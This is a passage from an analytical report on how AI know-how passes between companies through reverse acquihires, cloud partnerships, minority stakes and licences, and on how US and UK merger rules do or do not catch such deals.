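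Among reports on the most recent deals, CNA's *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* relies on one source. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports terms from a letter that Poolside, a start-up that builds AI models, sent to its investors. Many details about the chip designer Groq come from a lawsuit by two of its former engineers, described in National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq's "It's Really Not a Merger" Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit*.

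An asterisk marks a figure or claim that rests on press reports or on one side of a lawsuit.

| Deal | Price | Staff who moved | Licence | Remaining company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Over $650 million* | Almost all | Non-exclusive; all technology relevant to models and chatbots | New managers; turned to business customers |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | At least $330 million* | Share unpublished; included co-founder David Luan | Agent technology, models for text and images, some data | Independent; turned to business customers |
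| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $3 billion* | About 20%, with both founders | Non-exclusive; language-model technology | Continued without its founders |
| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | Undisclosed | About a quarter, with the founders | Non-exclusive; models for robots | Continued under new leadership |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion* | Share unpublished; chief executive, a co-founder and research staff | Non-exclusive; some technology | Cognition agreed to buy the rest three days later |
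| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion* | Nearly all engineers able to develop its chips* | Non-exclusive in name; chip technology | Later raised money at a value of $3.5 billion |
| Google and Contextual AI, May 2026 | $80–90 million* | More than 20 researchers, with the chief executive* | Licensed; terms unpublished | Not reported |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment* | Offers to 109 people; all three founders stay* | Non-exclusive; software for building models | Continues under its founders |

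Dina adds that Nvidia made a similar arrangement with Enfabrica, another hardware start-up, for about $900 million.

Like the price of Cursor, these prices do not measure how much know-how moved. They work out to about $55 million for each job offer at Poolside and less than $4.5 million for each researcher from Contextual AI, and it isn't plausible that a Poolside engineer knows twelve times as much as a Contextual AI researcher. The payments also buy software and, in most cases, the cooperation of investors. About $2.5 billion of Google's $3 billion went to buy out Character.AI's shareholders, and Griffith and Metz report that much of Amazon's payment to Adept went towards repaying the $414 million its investors had put in. Poolside plans to pass its whole $6 billion on to investors by the end of 2027.

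The share of staff who moved is a better guide, though it can mislead too. Google hired only about a fifth of Character.AI's staff, but that fifth included both founders. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Both founders had worked at Google before they started the company, so some of what they knew when they returned came from Google. Only what they learned in between could count as a transfer from Character.AI.

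Google hired Windsurf's leading researchers and licensed some of its technology. Cognition, a rival maker of AI coding tools, acquired the product, the intellectual property, the customers and the remaining staff. According to 이, Windsurf then had annual revenue of $82 million and more than 350 business customers. An ownership record would show only Cognition's purchase, so an analyst who relied on it would credit Cognition with all of Windsurf's capability and Google with none.

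Nvidia's deal with Poolside does not fit the usual pattern. The founders are staying, and the letter to investors describes the deal as neither an acquisition nor an acquihire. Nvidia's $1 billion investment, at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, would give it about 7.7% of the company if nobody else invested in the same round. But the licence covers the software Poolside used to build its models, and the 109 people who received offers presumably include many who know how to use it. For a company that wants to train its own models, the software and those people could be more useful than the founders and a finished model.

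### What happens to the company left behind

*What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) argues that these deals often hollow out the start-up, and Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026) calls what remains "effectively a shell company". If they are right, the state of the remaining company would be a useful sign of how much capability left it.

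Groq provides some evidence for this view, though most of it comes from plaintiffs in a lawsuit. According to their complaint, as described by National Law Review, Groq's board looked for buyers only after it had licensed the technology and released the engineers. It then contacted 36 parties, and none made a compelling offer for the rest of the company. The plaintiffs also claim that the remaining company was worth more than the board paid minority shareholders, because investors valued it at $3.5 billion eight weeks after those shareholders were cashed out. That valuation seems at odds with the lack of compelling offers, although bidders and investors may have judged different plans for the company.

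The valuation includes new cash, which has to be subtracted to estimate the value of what Nvidia left behind. Groq had raised $650 million and then another $350 million. If it still held all of this, investors valued the rest of the company at about $2.5 billion, an eighth of what Nvidia had paid. That fits the claim that Nvidia took most of what was valuable. It could also mean that Nvidia overpaid, or that investors doubted whether a small company could compete with Nvidia in selling chips. The US Justice Department has reportedly begun its own investigation of the deal.

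The other cases vary too much for a general rule. Inflection had to limit free use of Pi within six months, saying this would reduce the strain on its computers. Windsurf was still valuable enough that a competitor wanted it within days. Character.AI kept about four-fifths of its staff. A company may also change direction because its old plan was failing, which is often why it agreed to the deal. In that case, its later decline may have little to do with the people who left.

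### Telling a team transfer from ordinary hires

A start-up with sixty employees and annual staff turnover of 20% loses about one person a month, usually to different employers. If fifty leave for the same employer within a few weeks, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the number of departures alone is weak evidence of a planned transfer, because a start-up that runs out of money also loses most of its staff quickly, and one large rival may hire many of them.

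The clearest difference between these deals and ordinary hiring is that the old employer agrees to them. In an ordinary hire, the employer often learns of the move when the engineer resigns, and it keeps the right to sue if she takes confidential information. Inflection gave up its claims over the hiring in advance. According to the complaint, Groq also gave Nvidia a release that allowed it to recruit Groq's workforce. A company has little reason to sign such a document unless it expects to lose people it would otherwise fight to keep.

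As part of the agreement in a reverse acquihire, the buyer pays the start-up and often its investors. In ordinary hiring, a recruit may receive a large salary or bonus, but her old employer receives nothing. The Groq deal included $17 billion for the licence and $3 billion in Nvidia stock for the employees who joined. Matt Levine, a columnist quoted in National Law Review, sees nothing suspicious in the $3 billion, since companies commonly pay key staff extra in ordinary takeovers too. The plaintiffs argue that part of the $3 billion was the price of a functioning engineering organisation. If they are right, some of the payment for the team appears in the accounts as employee pay.

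A licence signed at the same time as the hires matters even more to what the recruits can do. It lets them use their old code, and perhaps their records of failed experiments, from their first day, instead of rebuilding from general skill whatever they could not otherwise lawfully reuse. But companies license technology for many reasons, and a licence without the staff may transfer little, for the reasons the CMA gave about technology that nobody keeps up to date.

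An analyst should also compare the jobs of the people who moved with the jobs needed to build a model, and give the head count less weight. Twenty specialists in one technique could not run the company they left, whereas Inflection's chief executive, chief scientist, engineers and product staff could carry on almost everything Inflection had done. A smaller group could do the same if it included someone from each essential part of the work.

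Showing that the new employer gained a capability also requires evidence that the recruits kept working together after they arrived. If Microsoft had scattered Inflection's staff across unrelated products, it would have kept their individual skills but lost much of what they knew as a team. In the earlier study of Wall Street analysts, those who moved alone did worse than those who brought colleagues. A practical reason to buy a whole team is that it has already divided up its work and settled how to develop a product. When former colleagues report to their old leader and work on a similar problem, the new employer has probably gained something it could not have gained by hiring people one at a time.

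Some buyers may hire a team mainly to keep it from a competitor. Mark Meador, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned of this in remarks quoted by Torys. Google's deal with Windsurf at least had that effect, because OpenAI had been negotiating for months to buy the company for about $3 billion. Google assigned the team it hired to AI coding for Gemini, which suggests that it also wanted to use the team's skills. In a purely defensive deal, the waiver, payment and licence could look exactly the same, but the old company would lose its capability without the new one gaining it. An observer could distinguish such a deal from a capability transfer only by looking at what the team worked on afterwards.

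## What partners and minority investors learn

A company that hires a start-up's team gains what the team knew when it left, while a partner can keep learning for as long as the partnership lasts. An investor with a minority stake may see plans and results that a developer would not show an ordinary customer.

The best public evidence of what passes between partners is the FTC's staff report on three partnerships, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to figures from the companies and the press, Microsoft had by then invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. All three cloud companies were also building their own models.

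### How far to trust the FTC study

In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies to hand over their agreements and the analyses they had prepared for senior managers. These documents are better evidence than press releases because managers used them to make decisions. But most show only what a company wanted or had a right to receive.

The FTC had to protect trade secrets, so it removed names and blacked out many passages. Readers usually learn that "at least one" partnership had a given feature, but not which one. Anyone who combines the most striking finding about each route may therefore describe a partnership that doesn't exist. The companies' documents stop in September 2024, and at least one of the three partnerships has changed a great deal since then.

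The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish the report, according to the FTC announcement, but two rejected the section on how the partnerships might affect competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or treat it with great scepticism. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared his concerns and described the evidence as "snapshots", but she also thought it gave a more detailed picture of these partnerships than anyone had published before.

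Their objection doesn't affect most of the evidence about know-how, which staff set out in the part describing the partnerships' terms. Both commissioners were content to publish that part. A few of the most revealing quotations, including the one about learning the "art" of refining models, come from the disputed section, but a company's own words are good evidence of its motives wherever they appear. The suggestion that cloud providers could use their partners' information to build competing products deserves more caution, because it is the staff's own judgement.

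### Models, code and training methods

Cloud companies gain knowledge from AI developers through rights to the developers' technology. FTC staff found that more than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. Internal documents also described direct access to the specifications of the newest models and the methods for developing, testing and deploying them.

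Early in one partnership, a document from the cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. One such insight might be a way to arrange the computation that gives the same result with fewer chips, which customers would struggle to work out from a model's answers. The phrase is probably the clearest sign in the study that a partner hoped for know-how that helps to build the next model. But the document called these "potential collaborations", and staff did not report whether the developer ever shared any such insights.

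How much a company learns from such access depends on what it plans to do with it. One cloud company saw its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, which gave it a reason to study everything it received. Executives at a cloud company, perhaps a different one, agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. A company that has rights to a model but nobody trying to build a better one may learn very little.

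In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work by itself. Microsoft never had to test this claim, and Nadella had good reason to reassure customers and investors when he made it, because OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

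In an internal document, at least one of the five companies described the risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" the research of their developer partners.

### Embedded staff

Embedded staff are employees of one partner who work inside the other's teams. At least one of the partnerships allowed such employees to develop products jointly and spend most of their time with the other company. One respondent called these exchanges "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about its technology.

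Like visitors to the laser laboratories Collins studied, embedded engineers can pick up details that nobody has written down, and they have months to do it. They can watch colleagues decide whether to stop a failing training run, and can ask them why. They then take that experience back to their own teams.

Knowledge can flow both ways, since each company may host the other's people and joint work teaches both sides. One document described an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner to make models respond faster, improve fine-tuning, support training and study new model designs. The cloud companies' engineers also met regularly with the developers to help fix problems that were holding up the developers' work. The developers learned how to run large jobs on their partner's machines. The cloud engineers may have learned something about how the developers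 train models, because it is hard to explain why a training run keeps crashing without describing how it works.

Embedding engineers in a partner's team has two advantages over hiring as a way to learn. A recruit's knowledge starts to go out of date when she leaves her old employer, while an embedded engineer keeps up with the team's current work. The partner's team is also allowed to answer the engineer's questions, unlike a recruit's former colleagues.

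Embedding is much harder for outsiders to see than hiring, because an embedded engineer keeps the same employer and probably the same public profile. A list of each company's employees would show no movement between two companies even if their staff shared an office. FTC staff also found emails and meetings between teams in these partnerships, which leave even less evidence for outsiders.

### Model outputs and other training data

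At least one cloud company could obtain the outputs of its partner AI developer's models and planned to train its own models on them. It wrote internally that this could "accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge the value of high-quality training data. Another cloud company wanted its partner developer's data directly.

A partner that trains its own model on another company's outputs is using distillation, as Musk admitted xAI had done with OpenAI's models, though a partner may have permission. Permission makes a large legal difference, but the technical result could be identical, so a test that finds traces of one company's outputs in another's model cannot by itself show whether anyone broke an agreement.

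Developers can also get data from their partners. The cloud companies own search engines, office software, shopping sites and other products that collect text, images and video on a scale no start-up can match, and much of this data is not public. At least one developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products. One cloud company also discussed building products that would help developers obtain data. If a developer trains a better model on this data, it has gained capability from its partner without learning a new method.

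### Joint chip design

Companies that design chips together have to share valuable information with each other. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, on future versions of Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI helped Microsoft refine and test its Maia chip. It takes years to design a chip and put it into service, so the designers need to know what kinds of calculation future models will require, how much memory they will use and how quickly thousands of chips must exchange results. A developer that answers these questions reveals much about where its research is heading.

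One cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed the future needs of AI infrastructure. It expected this knowledge to help its chips, networks and data centres compete with a rival's. In return, the developer sees confidential hardware plans and can prepare its software before the chips arrive. The developer may also persuade the chip designer to build a chip that suits the developer's models.

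A participant in one partnership estimated that joint design had given the cloud company's chips better performance for their price. Chip design is therefore one of the few routes for which staff reported a claimed improvement in what a company could do, as well as access to information. Staff did not publish the size of the gain, and the estimate came from a company with an interest in the partnership. If the estimate is right, some of the benefit may also have reached the developer's rivals, since anyone who rents a chip that Anthropic helped to improve gets the improvement too.

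### Performance and financial data

At least one cloud company could see how its partner's own paid service was performing and how many customers the service had. The company also viewed weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to provide this kind of information, which one respondent called "very sensitive".

The cloud company gets these figures from the developer, and they contain little technical know-how. They could still help a rival avoid building the wrong thing, because they show what customers will pay for and which products have disappointed them.

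Cloud companies can collect similar figures about developers in which they own nothing. All three run marketplaces that offer many companies' models, and they can see which models customers use. Microsoft's marketplace had nearly 1,700 models by mid-2024. At least one cloud company compared the use of its own models with that of others and used the comparison to make business decisions. FTC staff left open whether the cloud companies were copying the kinds of model that sold well.

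### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

The Microsoft partnership is the only one of the three in which the companies have since described the technology rights in some detail. They have rewritten those rights twice, and the table shows the published terms. The contract defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

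| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has rights through 2032, including to models built after AGI | Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
| Confidential research methods | Microsoft has rights until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | The joint announcement doesn't mention them |
| Sale through other clouds | Microsoft's Azure is the exclusive cloud for access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface, until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud, but its products normally appear on Azure first |

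In the October terms, OpenAI and Microsoft (2025) distinguished a model from the knowledge of how to make one. They defined "research" as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and the definition also covered models that OpenAI kept for internal use or research. They excluded weights, model architecture, fine-tuning code and the code that runs a finished model, so Microsoft's rights to those did not depend on the earlier expiry date. The listed exclusions do not include pretraining code or records of failed experiments, which are among the things Microsoft would most want if it were building its own model.

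On February 27, 2026, OpenAI said that its contract with Microsoft still treated AGI the same way, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would become non-exclusive, and they dropped the clause that could have ended Microsoft's access once OpenAI reached AGI. Both companies say the licence is non-exclusive now and runs through 2032, although *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, describes the non-exclusive licence as beginning after 2032.

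OpenAI addressed the future of the research methods only in a remark to the press, saying that it had set up a "wind-down process to no longer transfer frontier research IP", except for what Microsoft needs to commercialise the technology. This seems to be the latest public statement on the subject. The term "wind-down" also suggests that OpenAI had been transferring this research. OpenAI has not said publicly how long the process will last or what will count as commercial need.

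In late 2026, Microsoft can still obtain OpenAI's models and use them in products for another six years, but its supply of new research methods is ending or has already ended. It cannot return what its staff have learned since 2019. Its licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. Microsoft remains OpenAI's largest shareholder, with a stake that The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* puts at 27%. The stake did not change when the rights did, so a record of shareholdings would not have shown any of the revision.

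Microsoft has meanwhile begun to build larger models of its own. At its 2026 Build conference it presented seven, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, Microsoft trained that model from scratch on licensed data, without using models from OpenAI or any other outside company. If so, Microsoft did not distil OpenAI's models, but its engineers could still have applied methods they learned through the partnership.

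HotHardware concludes that OpenAI in effect helped train its biggest rival, which is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The models from Microsoft AI (MAI), Suleyman's division, could reflect some of OpenAI's methods, some of the Inflection team's work and a great deal of work by Microsoft's own researchers. Microsoft has published nothing that distinguishes these contributions.

### Material influence and the UK decision

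UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The highest is legal control, which usually comes with a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, the power to decide a company's policy alone without such a majority. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect the company's policy. An investor might have material influence because it owns a large stake, has expertise that the board tends to follow, or supplies something the company cannot do without. The CMA can review a deal when an investor first reaches any of these levels or moves from one to the next.

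The CMA began looking into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. It closed the case in March 2025. The law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Open and shut?* that the CMA found Microsoft had held material influence since 2019. The CMA had not investigated at the time and the deadline had long passed, so it could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

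There was a good deal of evidence that Microsoft had come close to controlling OpenAI. It was the largest investor, and internal documents showed that it was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and used its position to influence commercial policy. For years it had also exclusively supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, which gave it a way to apply pressure. But its formal vetoes were typical of a financial investor, and the CMA judged that it had influenced Altman's return but had not driven it. OpenAI had also negotiated with Apple and released features for Google Drive, which competes with Microsoft's OneDrive. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's policy.

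This finding concerned power, which is a poor guide to how much a partner learns. OpenAI's dealings with Apple counted as evidence of independence, but they did not stop OpenAI's technology from reaching Microsoft. A partner's power and its learning can even move in opposite directions. In January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could obtain computing power elsewhere in some circumstances, with Microsoft keeping a right of first refusal on new capacity. The CMA thought this might reduce Microsoft's ability to apply pressure, but nothing in Macfarlanes' account suggests that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology shrank too.

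The decision also shows that a partnership can run for years without a new change in the level of control. Microsoft crossed the lowest threshold of control in 2019 and, in the CMA's view, had crossed no other by 2025. In that time OpenAI grew from a small research company into the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft's rights came to cover technology that did not exist when the partnership began. An analyst who waited for another change in control would have reported none of this.

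### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that employs people to write, label and grade training data. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, moved to Meta to lead its work on superintelligence but kept his seat on Scale's board. A few colleagues went with him.

Meta therefore gained a stake in a supplier and hired the person who knew most about it. The deal differs from a reverse acquihire, in which the hiring company wants the start-up's own know-how, because Scale also held information about Meta's competitors. A developer that orders thousands of graded answers about tax law reveals that it wants its model to get better at tax law, and its instructions to the graders show what it considers a good answer. Scale's staff had seen such orders from several leading developers, and some customers had shown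 them unreleased products.

Reuters reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Google planned to stop working with Scale and that Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. Google was Scale's largest customer and had expected to pay it about $200 million in 2025. OpenAI was also reducing its work with Scale, but it had begun before Meta invested, so its departure is weaker evidence of how customers reacted to the deal. Scale said that it remained independent and would protect its customers' data. In July it cut about 14% of its staff, which its interim chief executive blamed on having expanded too fast.

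A customer's decision to leave a supplier is better evidence of what it fears than a complaint, because leaving takes time and disrupts its work. Google seems to have thought the risk serious enough to give up its main supplier of this kind of data, even though Meta had no voting rights. That makes sense if Google was worried about what Wang already knew and what he might still hear as a director, since neither depended on Meta having a vote.

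Other motives probably played a part. Google may have disliked sending money to a company half owned by a rival, and several of Scale's competitors were eager to take over the work. Nobody has shown publicly that Scale or Wang passed a customer's confidential information to Meta. The customers' reaction is good evidence that well-informed companies thought such a leak was possible, but they had to decide before anyone could know whether it would happen.

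The case also shows that capability could pass through a shared supplier between two companies that have no dealings with each other. Google and Meta used the same supplier, but Google did not license anything to Meta or lend it staff. Similarly, a cloud company's marketplace can collect information about developers the company has never invested in.

### What separation can stop

Partner companies can use an information barrier, a set of rules and technical controls that keep what one team receives from reaching another. A cloud company might store its partner's sales figures in a separate system, let only a few named people open them, record each time they do, and bar those people from planning competing products. This can work well for figures and files that the model-building team does not need.

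It works much less well for people whose job is to exchange knowledge. A company can't embed an engineer so that she learns how its partner trains models and also expect her to forget it when she returns. It can keep her away from competing projects for a while, though this has the same limits as garden leave. It can also embed fewer people. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each person with access has an independent 2% chance of passing on something useful in a given year. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

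1 − 0.98ⁿ.

With thirty people that is about 45%, and with five it is about 10%. A smaller group lowers the risk but slows the joint work that the companies became partners to do.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports cited by FTC staff. These shares don't let an investor vote to choose directors or block decisions, but the investor can still receive information under a separate contract. The FTC study shows that such contracts exist.

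Leaving a board does not necessarily end a partner's access to information. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up the following July, but a spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI. Before that, Reid Hoffman had sat on the boards of both companies for more than three years. A director in that position can leave the room when a conflict arises, but he still knows what he has learned at the other company.

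Claims that teams are separate also need checking. One cloud company said publicly that different people handled the decision to invest in its partner and the negotiation of the partner's spending on cloud services. Internal documents suggested that more than one respondent saw the investment and the cloud spending as linked, and one listed the cloud spending first among its reasons for the partnership. This example concerns money, not technology, but it shows that nominally separate teams can work toward the same plan.

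A contract can also forbid a partner from training on a model's outputs. This protects the developer only if the developer has some chance of noticing a breach. That may be why OpenAI improved its own safeguards when it agreed on new limits with SpaceX, as The Standard reported.

Outsiders can check very few of the safeguards that limit what partners and investors learn. Companies usually announce when they give up a board seat or buy non-voting shares, but these measures do the least to stop knowledge from moving. Outsiders would need access records and engineers' later assignments to tell whether a barrier around files or returning engineers has held, and companies almost never publish either.

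## What merger filings and investment screening reveal

Outsiders can rarely check what a partner or recruit has learned, but governments can order companies to hand over evidence, as the FTC did for its one-off study of cloud partnerships. Merger notification and foreign-investment screening are permanent systems that officials can use before a deal closes, while the know-how is still current. However, they apply only to certain kinds of deal, which lawmakers mostly defined with ownership in mind.

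### What companies must file before a US merger

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, the parties to a large deal must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait before closing. The law firm Davis Polk gives the current threshold as $133.9 million and the usual wait as 30 days. Some deals above the threshold are exempt.

In a merger filing, the parties submit their agreement, their revenue by industry, and studies that senior managers used to judge the deal's effect on competition or the savings it would bring. The studies are the most useful for detecting capability transfer, because a manager who wants approval for a deal has to explain what the company will gain from it.

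Mondaq's *After Federal Court Vacates HSR Rule, DOJ And FTC Seek Public Comment* (2026) describes a longer merger filing form, introduced in February 2025, that required added details of supply relationships, officers and directors. The list of directors could have drawn attention to someone in Reid Hoffman's position, with seats on the boards of two AI companies. A federal court in Texas struck the form down in February 2026. Companies have gone back to the old form, though they may still use the longer one.

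The public doesn't see these filings because the Act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests and generally lets the agencies disclose them only in legal proceedings. The agencies do announce when they let a waiting period end early, and they publish monthly totals. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 2,555 deals for the year to September 2026. According to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026), Washington and Colorado now require companies to send copies of their forms to the state attorney general. This requirement doesn't cover deals that need no federal filing.

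### Why most AI hiring deals need no filing

The HSR Act covers purchases of assets, of voting shares, and of controlling interests in non-corporate businesses, so it does not normally cover hiring. An exclusive licence can count as a purchase of assets because the owner gives up its own right to use the technology. The agencies have not usually treated a non-exclusive licence as a purchase, because the owner keeps everything it had, although the licensee can learn as much from it as from an exclusive one.

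*Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) summarises a discussion of reverse acquihires among lawyers and economists. The panellists agreed that these deals generally need no HSR filing. Laura-Lucia Richter, an economist at Google, said that companies choose the structure mainly for speed. Ryan Quillian, a lawyer formerly at the FTC, said that avoiding the filing and its waiting period added to the appeal.

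Non-voting shares also fall outside the Act until the holder converts them into voting shares. Meta's 49% of Scale AI and the stakes that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic are all non-voting. In a March request for public comments, the FTC (2026) complained that by the time an investor converts its stake, the deal under review may already have eliminated a competitor. Options raise a similar problem because companies generally have to file only when the holder exercises them. SpaceX could therefore hold an option to buy Cursor, and train a model with Cursor, before either company had to file.

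### The rule against avoiding a filing

Companies may not structure a deal just to avoid filing under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Under an FTC rule, officials ignore any step taken for that purpose and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

In a case about heart valves, for example, Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech for $115 million plus later payments of about $1.8 million, which was below the filing threshold of $119.5 million. At the same time, it agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis itself. The government said the two payments belonged to one deal and that some of the $25 million was really extra payment for JC Medical. Adding less than $3 million of it to the price would have put the deal over the threshold.

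A court entered the settlement on November 3, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. The companies denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $12 million, which the FTC called the largest penalty ever for failing to make an HSR filing. The FTC found the alleged violation only because it was investigating a separate deal in depth, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. An analyst with only public records would have had little chance of finding it.

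The rule would be harder to apply to an AI hiring deal than to the Edwards purchase. Once officials ignored the way Edwards had allegedly divided its payments, the deal was an ordinary purchase of a company. If they treated Nvidia's hires from Groq and its non-exclusive licence as a single deal, they would still have to show that the combination amounts to a purchase of assets.

They also have to show the companies' purpose. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* asks whether the companies would have chosen the same structure if they had no filing to avoid, and argues that in most cases they would, because they need to move quickly. This is only partly convincing. The deals are quick partly because the companies skip the 30-day wait that follows a filing, so wanting to move quickly is partly wanting to avoid a filing.

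The daily penalty is small for a company of Nvidia's size. A WilmerHale briefing published by Mondaq in early 2026 gives the maximum as $53,088 a day. A full year at that rate is about $19.4 million, roughly 0.1% of the $20 billion reported for the Groq deal. Settlements can be much larger, though. Robinson reports a proposed $250 million penalty for the investment firm KKR over alleged filing violations.

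### What US officials did in 2026

Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, told Bloomberg in January that hiring deals had become "a big enough deal" for the agency to examine closely. He said that no single rule could determine when companies must report such deals, but that the FTC might issue guidance in the coming months. According to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, he stressed that the HSR Act applies when a company acquires "assets or stock", which leaves open whether a hired team counts as an asset.

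On February 4, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Justice Department to "block or reverse" any such deals that were effectively mergers. Their letter said these deals let companies consolidate "talent, information and resources". This nearly describes capability transfer, although the senators' stated concern was higher prices and less innovation.

The March request for comments went further than Ferguson's interview by raising the possibility of changing the filing rules to cover reverse acquihires and some non-exclusive licences. Willkie's *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification* (2026) quotes the agencies' worry about unreported deals that have "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". Under a rule with that test, whether a deal was covered would depend on how badly the old company fared.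 The rule might cover the Groq deal but miss the one with Character.AI, which kept most of its staff.

Any filing rule written for these deals will have gaps. A rule that applied when a company hired at least half of a start-up's staff and licensed its technology would have covered Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but not Google's with Character.AI or Amazon's with Covariant. Lowering the share to one-fifth would probably cover those two deals, but also many cases in which a small firm loses a few people to a customer that already licenses its software. A rule based on payments to the old employer would exclude most ordinary hiring, but at the current merger-filing threshold it would miss Google's deal with Contextual AI, for which Google reportedly paid $80–90 million.

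Davis Polk (2026) warned that a badly drafted rule could require many filings for everyday business. The agencies receive about 213 filings a month, and software companies constantly sign non-exclusive licences. The request drew 55 comments, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust HSR Update* (2026), many about the cost of the longer form.

### The investigation of Nvidia and Groq

In September, the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust review of its deal with Groq. The report was based on two people with knowledge of the inquiry (CNA, *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*). Officials opened the case soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025 and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information (The Indian Express, *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with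 Groq*). The two people said that the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, and that it might find no wrongdoing.

Nvidia replied that the deal showed that the American system rewards entrepreneurs and lets inventors and workers pursue their dreams. Groq still sells cloud computing, and Nvidia planned to take part in the $350 million funding round Groq announced in August.

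Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects the case to be hard to prove because antitrust law generally focuses on changes of control, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. This overstates the problem somewhat, since US merger law also covers asset purchases that leave the seller independent. The harder question is therefore whether Nvidia bought any assets.

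By October the Groq deal had become part of a wider inquiry into Nvidia's conduct. According to Reuters reporting in Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, officials were asking whether Nvidia had offered larger allocations of its AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If Nvidia was offering Groq processors to its customers, Groq's technology had reached Nvidia's product line, which is better evidence that capability moved than anything in the licence.

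The US Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether Google structured its deal with Character.AI to avoid merger review. Google says that it holds no shares in Character.AI and that Character.AI remains a separate company.

By early December 2026, no case against an AI hiring deal had become public, and the FTC had not issued the guidance that Ferguson mentioned. In November, companies were still waiting for a proposed filing rule, which the FTC had told a court it expected to issue by the end of the year.

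An open investigation is weak evidence that capability moved, because officials can start one based on a deal's structure alone. The documents it gathers could be excellent evidence, since Nvidia may have had to explain internally what it expected Groq's engineers to contribute. But the public may never see them unless the department sues or they are otherwise released.

### Can a company acquire people?

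The HSR Act determines which deals companies must report, but not which deals are illegal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits a company from acquiring shares or assets where the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, whether or not the companies had to report the deal.

David Wong's Yale Law Journal comment, *An Acquisition by Another Name*, argues that Section 7 can reach reverse acquihires, as National Law Review explains. An AI start-up may have little of value beyond what its researchers and engineers know and can do together. If a larger company pays the start-up and hires those people, Wong thinks it has acquired economically significant assets, even though the start-up still exists. He argues that a court should therefore look at what changed hands and whether competition suffered. Otherwise, he warns, companies could use these deals to concentrate critical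 capabilities without a formal merger.

The director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition suggested that the agencies might count people as assets for HSR purposes. Quillian replied on the panel that the deals often transfer no assets at all, and pointed to Section 6 of the Clayton Act, which declares that human labour is not a commodity. He also thought the FTC would be in an awkward position if it challenged mass hiring while telling the public that workers should be free to change jobs.

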